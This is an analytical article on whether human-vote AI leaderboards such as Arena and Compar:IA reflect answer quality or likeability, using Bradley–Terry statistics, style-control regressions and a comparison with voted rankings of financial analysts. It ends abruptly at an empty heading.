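# Do human-vote AI leaderboards measure quality or likeability? A comparison with voted rankings of financial analysts

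## How votes become a ranking, and what quality could mean

A human-vote leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The largest is Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models, read both answers and vote. It has become the usual way to compare the strongest systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026).

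People may vote for an answer because it is correct and useful, or because it reads well, sounds confident or agrees with them. Quality is how correct and useful an answer is, including the parts that the voter cannot check. Likeability is whatever wins votes without making the answer more correct or useful. A score built from votes mixes the two in unknown proportions. The same uncertainty applies to much older polls in which investors vote for the best financial analysts.

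Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and collected its first votes in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out its method. The founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, ran it as LMArena for the rest of that year and renamed it Arena on 28 January 2026. By June 2026 the site had more than 10 million visitors a month and had gathered over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. The text leaderboard, which people usually mean by "Arena", is based on far fewer votes. Arena's Peter Gostev put the total at more than 5.5 million in a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026).

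### One battle

Arena compares models in what it calls battles. A user types a question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe to take with tablets for high blood pressure. Arena draws two models, sends both the question and shows their answers side by side as A and B. The user can vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with the same pair until one seems better. After the vote, the site reveals both models' names and, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, draws a new pair for the next reply.

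The models' names stay hidden so that a lab's reputation cannot win votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking, and Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to discard conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. Visitors can also compare two models that they pick by name, or chat with just one. For a long time nothing from those modes reached the leaderboard, but since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the resulting votes have counted since 12 May.

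This procedure does not define "better" for the voter. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks because they saw no practical way to hold so many strangers to one marking scheme. As a result, one voter rewards accuracy, another rewards a friendly tone, and both press the same button. LMArena accepted this in a 2025 post to its users: "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!"

The voter is also the person who asked the question, which helps them judge whether an answer met their need. But people often ask about things they do not know, which makes it harder for them to judge whether an answer is factually correct.

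### From votes to scores

Arena first rated models with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains why the group stopped using Elo. Unlike a chess player, whose skill changes over the years, a released language model mostly stays the same, and Arena has the complete record of its battles. It can therefore ignore the order of the votes and fit them all at once.

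The statistical tool for that is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With equal strengths, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As a rises further above b, the probability approaches one. A computer fits the model by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena shows some pairs far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues gave less weight to votes on more common pairs. LMArena later published the code behind its leaderboards and samples of votes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

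Raw strengths are small decimals, so the published scores use the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of strength comes to about 174 points. In points, the formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The gaps between leading models are small. On 7 September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1507 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489. Both figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With an 18-point gap, the leader should win about 52.6% of battles between the two, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 0.526. A gap of 100 points would mean 64%, and a gap of 200 points 76%.

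Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate, and if all models became worse by the same amount, the scores would not move. A vote for "both are bad" is useful feedback, but this kind of scale cannot record it because the vote favours neither response. According to the same summary of Gostev's talk at AI Engineer, choosing the better response does not establish that either response is good.

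Each score has a margin of error that shrinks as votes accumulate. As a rule of thumb, halving the margin takes four times as many votes. On 30 November 2026, IT之家 listed the new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1527 points, give or take 10, on 4,255 votes. Meta's Muse Wonder had about four times as many votes and a margin of 6. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had 84,109 votes and a margin of 3.

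Arena uses these margins to calculate what it calls a rank spread, the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose lowest plausible score is above the model's highest plausible score. Kimi K3 was twelfth in September with a score of 1489 and a margin of 5, so its highest plausible score was 1494. On the rounded figures, only four models had lowest plausible scores above that, so Kimi K3 could have been as high as fifth. Claude Fable 5's lowest plausible score was 1502, so its 18-point lead over Kimi K3 was small but too large to put down to chance.

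### Precision and validity

A score is precise if a second batch of votes would give nearly the same number, and valid if it measures what readers think it measures. Margins of error and rank spreads describe only precision.

LMArena describes its target modestly, saying the leaderboard is "designed to show which AI models people genuinely prefer". In a conference poster, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction the ultimate measure. IT之家 notes alongside its weekly tables that they reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. The score is, almost by definition, a valid measure of what Arena's visitors prefer, but problems arise when a lab, a journalist or a buyer treats it as a measure of quality.

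How wrong that reading is depends on what voters respond to. In the ibuprofen question, the user can see whether the answer addressed the question, made sense, and kept to two sentences if asked to. A user who requests code can run the program. Voters can check merits like these, and on them a vote is good evidence of quality.

Voters cannot or will not check some other merits of an answer. Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of some blood-pressure drugs and strain the kidneys, and an answer that leaves this out is worse whether or not the reader notices. But a model loses no votes for an omission or false claim that nobody notices. Checking also takes time. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles and verify the claims with a search engine, each battle took three to five minutes. Ordinary voters agreed with these judges somewhat less often than the judges agreed with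 each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Presentation is the length, formatting and tone of an answer, as distinct from its content. Everyone can see it at a glance, including people who know nothing about the subject. It overlaps with likeability but isn't identical to it, because presentation can also improve quality. A numbered list can improve a set of instructions by making them easier to follow, but it only makes a one-line answer look thorough. Reasonable people will disagree about when presentation improves quality and when it only adds appeal, and no statistical method can settle the question.

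A single vote does not show which of these influenced the voter. For example, in the poster's sample battle, answer A misreads the question, answer B is labelled "Correct, well organized", and the user votes for B. The user may have preferred B for its correctness, its organisation or both. Arena later discussed this problem through a thought experiment about a model that is strong on code and facts but writes tersely. It also introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates scores with measured presentation features held equal.

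As models improve, voters may also be able to check less of what makes an answer good. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that anyone could see that GPT-4 solved harder problems than GPT-3.5, but that people are poor judges of an answer's content once models pass roughly GPT-4's level. He thinks this is the main reason Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models did poorly on the leaderboard, although many users thought they were the best available for most of 2024. Another possible explanation is that the users who admired Claude Sonnet were asking it for different things than Arena's visitors were.

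### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on checking. Suppose a plain, correct answer meets a polished, wrong one. Voters who can check the facts choose the correct answer 90% of the time, allowing for a few who slip. Voters who cannot check choose it 40% of the time, because the polish is all they have to go on. If c is the share of voters who can check, the correct answer's share of the vote is

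0.9 × c + 0.4 × (1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.5 × c

This reaches one half when c is 0.2. Whenever fewer than 20% of voters can check, the correct answer loses.

| Voters who can check | Votes for the correct answer | Same result in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 |
| 10% | 45% | −35 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | +108 |
| 100% | 90% | +382 |

Suppose that 10% of voters can check the answers, so that the correct answer's true share of the vote is 45%. After 100 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so it is still unclear which answer voters favour. After 10,000 votes, the margin is about one point, and we can be confident that they favour the wrong answer. Another million votes would only strengthen that finding. More votes reduce noise, the random scatter that differs from one batch to the next, but they don't reduce bias, because it shifts every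 batch in the same direction.

The damage comes entirely from the 40%. If voters who cannot check the answers chose at random, their votes would cancel out, and even a handful of informed voters would tip the result the right way. A crowd can therefore rank answers correctly even when most of its voters cannot check them, as long as those voters don't lean toward one answer, but polish makes them do so. In practice, the result depends on how many voters can check and how far presentation sways the rest.

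A model's score averages over many prompts, and on most of them both answers may be correct, so rare errors have little effect on the score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the polished model is wrong in one battle out of ten and the plain model never is. When both are right, voters prefer the polished one 55% to 45%. When the polished one is wrong, half the voters can check, and the plain model takes 65% of the votes, as in the table. The plain model then wins 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 65%, or 47%, of the votes overall. That puts it 21 points behind, slightly more than the distance between first and twelfth place in September. Even if every voter could check, and nearly every error was spotted, the plain model would win only 49.5%. The less reliable model would still rank higher, because the slight preference for polish affects the 90% of battles where both models are right, while the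 strong preference for the correct answer affects only the other 10%.

Some biases are easy to remove because Arena records what triggers them. When one-model chats began turning into battles, Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the fit estimates the size of each advantage and removes it from the scores. Style control does the same for features that a program can count, such as length. But the record of a battle does not show whether a claim about ibuprofen is true. Somebody or something has to check the claim, and the factuality weight is the share of a combined Arena score that comes from such checks rather than from votes.

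### Why finance offers a test

Polls of financial analysts raise the same question, but analysts' forecasts can eventually be checked against the facts. The voters are buy-side investors, professionals who manage money and use other people's research. They vote for sell-side analysts, who work at brokerages and publish earnings forecasts and stock recommendations. The magazine *Institutional Investor* has run such a poll, the All-America Research Team, since 1972, and New Fortune runs one in China. Both produce voted rankings, which are based on opinions. Companies report their actual earnings within months of a forecast, and StarMine uses such outcomes in its awards to produce a measured ranking of forecast accuracy and stock picking. Researchers can therefore compare the analysts investors voted best with those whose forecasts were closest, which is seldom possible for the open-ended questions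 people bring to Arena. The two kinds of poll differ, because investors vote for named people they may have dealt with for years, while Arena's users judge two anonymous texts. But investors are also professionals with money at stake, so if likeability sways them too, lack of expertise cannot fully explain its effect on votes.

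## What the votes measure reliably

The main alternative to voting is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks check correctness directly, but their questions tend to leak into the text that labs use for training, and a model that has memorised the answers scores well without being any more capable. Benchmarks also can't test much of what people want from a chatbot, because requests such as a wedding speech or a travel plan have no single right answer.

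Arena avoids the leak because its users write their own questions. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, and counts questions as repeats when software scores their similarity in meaning above a set threshold. About 75% of each day's questions resembled nothing from an earlier day, and under 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. Most repeats were greetings, stock tests such as how many r's are in "strawberry", or the same question tried by one person on several pairs of models. A lab therefore has very little to memorise, though it can still study which kinds of answer win.

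The questions also cover a wide range. LMSYS sorted its early questions into 600 topics, the largest of which made up about 1% of the total. Some topics separate models far better than others. LMSYS had GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70B answer 30 questions on each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A model's score therefore depends partly on what people ask, and LMSYS expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

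### Agreement with experts

The graduate students who fact-checked 160 battles for LMSYS agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. These 2024 figures are less reassuring because every battle was between GPT-4-Turbo, then the top model, and a much weaker one, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Lopsided matches produce agreement almost automatically. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and one of the students chose it 89.4% of the time. If both had picked at random at those rates, without reading anything, their expected rate of agreement would have been

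0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

or about 75%. They actually agreed 72.8% of the time. The table repeats the sum for the other pairs of judges. It leaves ties aside, so the last column is approximate.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Agreement from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and first expert | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and second expert | 78% | 73% |
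| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and first expert | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and second expert | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

With so few battles, each figure could be several points off. Voters and experts clearly picked the same model as the stronger one. The evidence that they agreed about individual answers is much weaker, especially in battles against Llama-2-13B, where the experts agreed well with each other but the voters agreed with them little more often than chance.

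Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, ran a better test on battles in which users asked about images. Four doctoral students judged about five English battles for every pair of models, including closely matched ones. On a subset of 100 battles, excluding ties, the students agreed with users 72% of the time and with one another 77%. Model scores fitted to the students' votes had a correlation of 0.88 with scores fitted to the users' votes, where 1 is a perfect match. So a crowd can replace experts for ranking models. But the students recorded which answer they preferred, and the same polished errors may have misled both them and the users.

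Experts do not vote on accuracy alone either. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who compared answers to their own medical questions. The clinicians explained 153 of those votes, and about a third of the explanations praised depth and detail, while about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The clinicians may still have paid attention to errors, since accuracy gives no reason to prefer one answer when both are right.

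Crowds look worse when asked to rate one specific quality. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On consistency, which here means whether a summary sticks to the facts in its source, the crowd scored −0.35 and an AI judge, Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.65. The workers hardly distinguished consistency from the other three criteria in their ratings, as if they were recording one general impression. But they were rating summaries out of five, and an Arena voter has the easier job of choosing between two answers to their own question.

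Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the user preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Individual mistakes like this are easy to believe, but the 52% is harder to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it picked the votes or handled ties. Random choices between two answers would disagree with an expert's about half the time. If the sample were representative, Arena's votes would therefore be close to worthless, which does not fit the 72% agreement in VisionArena.

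### Harsher voters, steady comparisons

If voters' standards drift, votes from different years may not be comparable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for drift in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that had not changed, which were dated versions that companies publish as fixed and models whose files anyone can download. Any shift in the verdicts on such a pair should come from the voters, their questions or the website.

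Voters became harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both years, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise, because Chen and colleagues also found it when they compared voters with their own earlier votes. New voters were also harsher from the start. Changes to the site and differences in the language, subject and difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise.

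The most likely explanation is that voters had become used to better models. An August 2024 model would be expected to beat a May 2023 model about 78% of the time, yet voters rejected both answers in about a fifth of battles in each of those months. The data cannot show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its faults. The second change would make their votes more accurate.

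By contrast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for A or B) had no trend during 2024. It changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, so a drift of more than about two points either way over the seven and a half months of data is unlikely. The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by as much as nine points, but Arena had few votes then. The steadiness in 2024 supports the decision to rank models by comparisons, since marks out of ten would probably have drifted along with the "both are bad" votes.

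The flat line is weaker evidence about correctness. Chen and colleagues define the stronger model as the one with the higher score, and that score comes from the same votes. If users had favoured confident mistakes at a constant rate all year, the line would have been just as flat.

### Close relatives and close races

Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption, because the fitted scores determine how often any model should beat any other, including pairs that voters have never compared. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that these predictions are wrong for closely related models. Judging by both models' results against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, which implies a gap of 105 rating points instead of 73.

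To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues put a multiplier, k, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (b − a)))

The ordinary formula has k = 1. A larger k makes a contest more one-sided for the same gap in strength. On Arena's 2023–2024 votes, excluding ties, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. If ties count as half a win for each model, as they do on Arena, k falls to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gives results in the same direction.

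One plausible reason is that near-copies answer in mostly the same way, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways at once, and because voters' tastes vary, their votes split more evenly. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

The overall order is still reliable because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for family ties changed models' scores by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. The error matters most to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. If the lab relies on votes against other models, its estimate of the difference will be off by about 2.5 points no matter how many votes it collects, so it needs direct votes between the two versions.

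First place is far less secure than the order as a whole. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both were votes in which GPT-4-1106-preview had lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a loss lowers a model's score more than a loss to a close rival, because the formula treats it as very unlikely.

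This was a deliberate search for the worst case, and deleting two votes at random would very rarely have the same effect. The two leaders were also versions of the same model, and their scores were too close for either to have a strong claim to first place. Other close races are fragile too. In the same test, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top NBA team.

The top rank was much harder to change on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with expert judges. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the carefully written questions probably explain this. Experts cannot be the whole explanation, because with AI judges, changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 judgments, a far larger share than in any of the crowd-voted arenas. MT-Bench also had only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top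 less likely.

### Votes against benchmarks

Benchmarks are one way to compare the votes with something outside them, usually through a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports rank correlations with Arena scores for nine models of that time. They were 0.56 for MMLU and 0.37 for GPQA, two exams with answer keys, and 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, which use AI judges to rate open-ended answers. With only nine models, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.70 to stand out from chance, so the exam results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

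In a more recent study, *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents six days each to turn the same base model, which had learned to predict text but not to converse, into a useful assistant. They then tested the assistants on benchmarks and in blind battles. They measured benchmark progress by how far each assistant had closed the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished version, taking the median of 12 benchmarks. Progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control.

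The formula shows how little it takes to move such a figure. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two lists and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the style-controlled ratings, the squared differences add up to 46, which gives a correlation of 1 − 276/990, or 0.72. The assistant trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first in both lists. Without it, the correlation among the other nine is 0.62, too low to distinguish from chance. By a standard approximation, the plausible range for the original 0.73 is roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The human ratings are also uncertain because they come from only 795 votes. Benchmarks and votes probably have something in common, but ten models are too few to measure how much.

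They also cannot show what the common element is. The typical length of an assistant's answers had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its unadjusted human rating, slightly higher than that of benchmark progress. WildBench matched the voters more closely than any other single benchmark, at 0.95, but it uses an AI judge to rate chat answers, and that judge may share the voters' tastes. AIME 2026, a mathematics exam with definite answers, reached only 0.10. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth with voters, partly because it sometimes used up its allowance on long hidden reasoning and was then forced to answer.

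In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's version, and the median gain was 28 rating points. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the assistants that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. The assistant that gained the most rating points, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508. The added length may not have been padding, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences and a fuller answer may well have served people better in ways that no benchmark measured.

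Collecting more votes would not show whether the leaderboard measures quality or likeability, because more votes do not remove a shared tendency to favour polish. A clear lead on Arena reflects a lasting preference, but it does not show that the preferred model is more often correct. A lead of a few points may not even reflect a lasting preference.

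## How length, formatting and tone move votes

Length and layout can affect the scores because most battles are between answers that differ in at least one of them, which is why LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the work was prompted by OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranking surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models ranking lower than their reputation suggested. Goedecke later tried to explain this puzzle.

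### Adding style to the formula

The Bradley–Terry model is easiest to extend when written in terms of odds. A model that wins 60% of its battles against another has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the model, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning is simply the gap in strength:

log-odds of A winning = a − b

Other influences on the vote can go into the same sum, and Arena gives this as one of its reasons for using the model. LMSYS added four: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. For each one, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total:

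relative difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total matters because a gap of 20 tokens is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. The relative differences are 0.02 and 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary from battle to battle. If z stands for a rescaled difference and g for its coefficient, the full formula is

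log-odds of A winning = (a − b) + g₁ × z(length) + g₂ × z(lists) + g₃ × z(headers) + g₄ × z(bold)

A computer fits the strengths and the four coefficients together. The style-controlled score uses only the strengths, so it predicts how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting.

The fit can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same two models meet many times and the gap in length varies between battles. If model A does better against model B when A's answer is longer, the length coefficient goes up, but if A does equally well at any length, its wins count towards its strength.

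LMSYS's coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. To see what they mean, take two answers to the ibuprofen question, A with 300 tokens and B with 200. The relative difference is 100/500, or 0.2. Suppose that this is one standard deviation, that A is also one standard deviation ahead on lists, and that the two are level on headers and bold. If the models are equally strong, then

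log-odds of A winning = 0 + 0.249 × 1 + 0.031 × 1 = 0.280

which is a 57% chance of winning, or an advantage of 49 rating points. Now suppose that B's model is really 30 points stronger. A still wins about 53% of the time. If A's model kept this lead in length and lists in every battle, an ordinary fit would put it 19 points ahead, and style control would put it 30 points behind.

### The ranking with and without style

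Length had by far the largest coefficient in 2024. When LMSYS left it out and adjusted for formatting alone, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold from 0.019 to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the formatting coefficients also reflect the effect of length when the formula omits it.

With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th overall and tied for first on a subset of harder questions, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Presentation explains part of the Claude models' low rankings, though they still ranked behind OpenAI's and Google's best models overall. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on the harder questions, although LMSYS also listed it among the models that rose substantially.

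Length had the largest coefficient, but adjusting for it did not always change a model's rank the most. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The change in rank depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is, and Claude 3 Opus probably stood out more for its plain formatting than for its short answers.

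Voters on Scale AI's leaderboard, a rival to Arena, also favour long answers. Scale AI supplies data to AI labs and runs the leaderboard inside its own chat application, where 89% of users have a college degree. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures include any effect of better models writing more. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

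In a blog post, Liu (2026) tested how well presentation alone predicts votes by running a regression on about 98,000 Arena battles. The regression used 11 features of the text, mostly length and formatting, and no information about the content of the answers. Given one win and one loss at random, it identified the win 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the figure was 58.5%, which is much too close to guessing to support Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". Two models that are equal on average can also give answers of very different quality to the same question, so even in these battles the longer or better organised answer may have been the better one.

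### Tone, emoji and today's default

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. LMArena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and added these classes and the number of emoji to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every class except negative, including very negative answers, which beat them 54% of the time. LMArena attributes that result to users who had asked the chatbot to roast them.

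Those win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. The regression accounts for both, and in it tone mattered much less. The coefficient was 0.029 for very positive tone, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect, at −0.004. The adjustment still changed the ranking. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which has a drier tone, rose.

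One of LMArena's examples shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of tone. The user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer tells the user there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. Gemini was instructed to label only the tone, so the answer counts as negative. If it lost its battle, the loss would make a negative tone look less popular, even though the user may have voted against it because it was wrong.

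Style control began as an optional view and was the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. Arena implied this in its changelog on 26 August, when it made an exception for the search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. The text leaderboard still opened with style control on in late October 2026, according to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference. Arena's archive of past rankings, released in 2026, includes versions with and without style control for text, questions about images, search and documents, but only one version for web development and for image and video generation.

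LMArena said in 2025 that it would soon add the adjustment for sentiment to every category. Its changelog, which starts in July 2025, lists no such change in its first 15 months. As far as Arena's public record shows, the default ranking corrects for length and formatting but not for sentiment.

### What 137,000 French votes add

The most detailed study of presentation is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It uses votes from Compar:IA, which works much like Arena and which the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The study covers 137,293 French-language votes that favoured one answer over the other, and its main results cover 116 models. Some conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text that the user had seen when voting.

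The analysis covered three kinds of feature: formatting, length, and language, which included readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words or word pieces, which makes it nearly independent of the answer's total length. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer is one standard deviation ahead of its opponent on a feature. The formula for every column also includes each model's strength.

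| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses 127,092 votes, because some answers lacked a language measure. Its figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero, as is the +0.8% for code blocks in the previous column. Nearly every formatting figure shrinks as more features are added to the formula, since answers with a lot of bold text also tend to have headers, lists and more words. The figures for bold text and varied vocabulary shrink least, and readability adds little.

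These effects are small. In an otherwise even match, an 11% rise in the odds means the bolder answer wins 52.6% of the time, and a 16.8% rise means it wins 53.9%. Those increases are worth 18 and 27 points on the rating scale, which is enough to matter at the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps between models are just as small.

The coefficients are not directly comparable with LMSYS's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences rather than relative ones. Their data do show why relative differences make sense, since the same number of extra words helps a short answer far more than a long one. A lead of one standard deviation in length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones.

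#### Between models and within them

Much of the link between presentation and votes comes from differences between models. When Zilinskas and colleagues used a formula that ignored which models were competing, longer sentences went with 23.7% higher odds of winning. When they added a strength estimate for each model, the figure fell to 2.3%. Models that write long sentences are popular, but a given model gains almost nothing when its sentences are longer than usual. The same change cut the figure from 29.1% to 11.0% for bold text and from 32.3% to 16.8% for vocabulary.

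Models' answers differ in more than layout, so the remaining 11% does not measure what a model would gain by adding bold text to an answer and changing nothing else. A refusal, for example, is usually short and plain, and it may lose because it refuses. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals, correctness and question difficulty among the factors their formula leaves out.

The effect of bold text also depended on the length of the conversation. Controlling for the other features, bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after a single exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary hardly changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may rely on bold text when they have little else to go on, and rely on it less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up question. But users decide whether to continue, and those who do may ask different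 questions or read more carefully.

#### Closer to capability?

Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking broadly intact, reversing the expected winner in only 5.3% of battles. But adjusting for everything moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies its own style control by default, shows similar jumps. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without the adjustment and first with it, while Mistral Medium went from second to 28th. Both changes look like corrections to anyone who already believes GPT-5.3 is the better model, but other changes do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th, below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12th, even though it scores 155 to Flash's 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one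 scale.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven measures of capability that do not depend on votes. Adjusting for presentation did not bring the rankings closer to these measures, as it should have if presentation merely obscured differences in ability. For the 38 models scored on the Epoch index, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after the adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the adjustment for everything. For 32 models on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, the figures were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66.

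Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but each drop is small enough to be chance, and the seven tests are not independent because many of the same models appear in several of them. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium have no matching score on the Epoch index, so the comparison leaves out the two largest changes. The result fits with RSI Arena, where style control left the correlation between votes and benchmarks almost unchanged. There is no good evidence so far that style-controlled rankings track ability better than raw ones, and there is some weak evidence that they track it slightly worse.

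### Bias or merit

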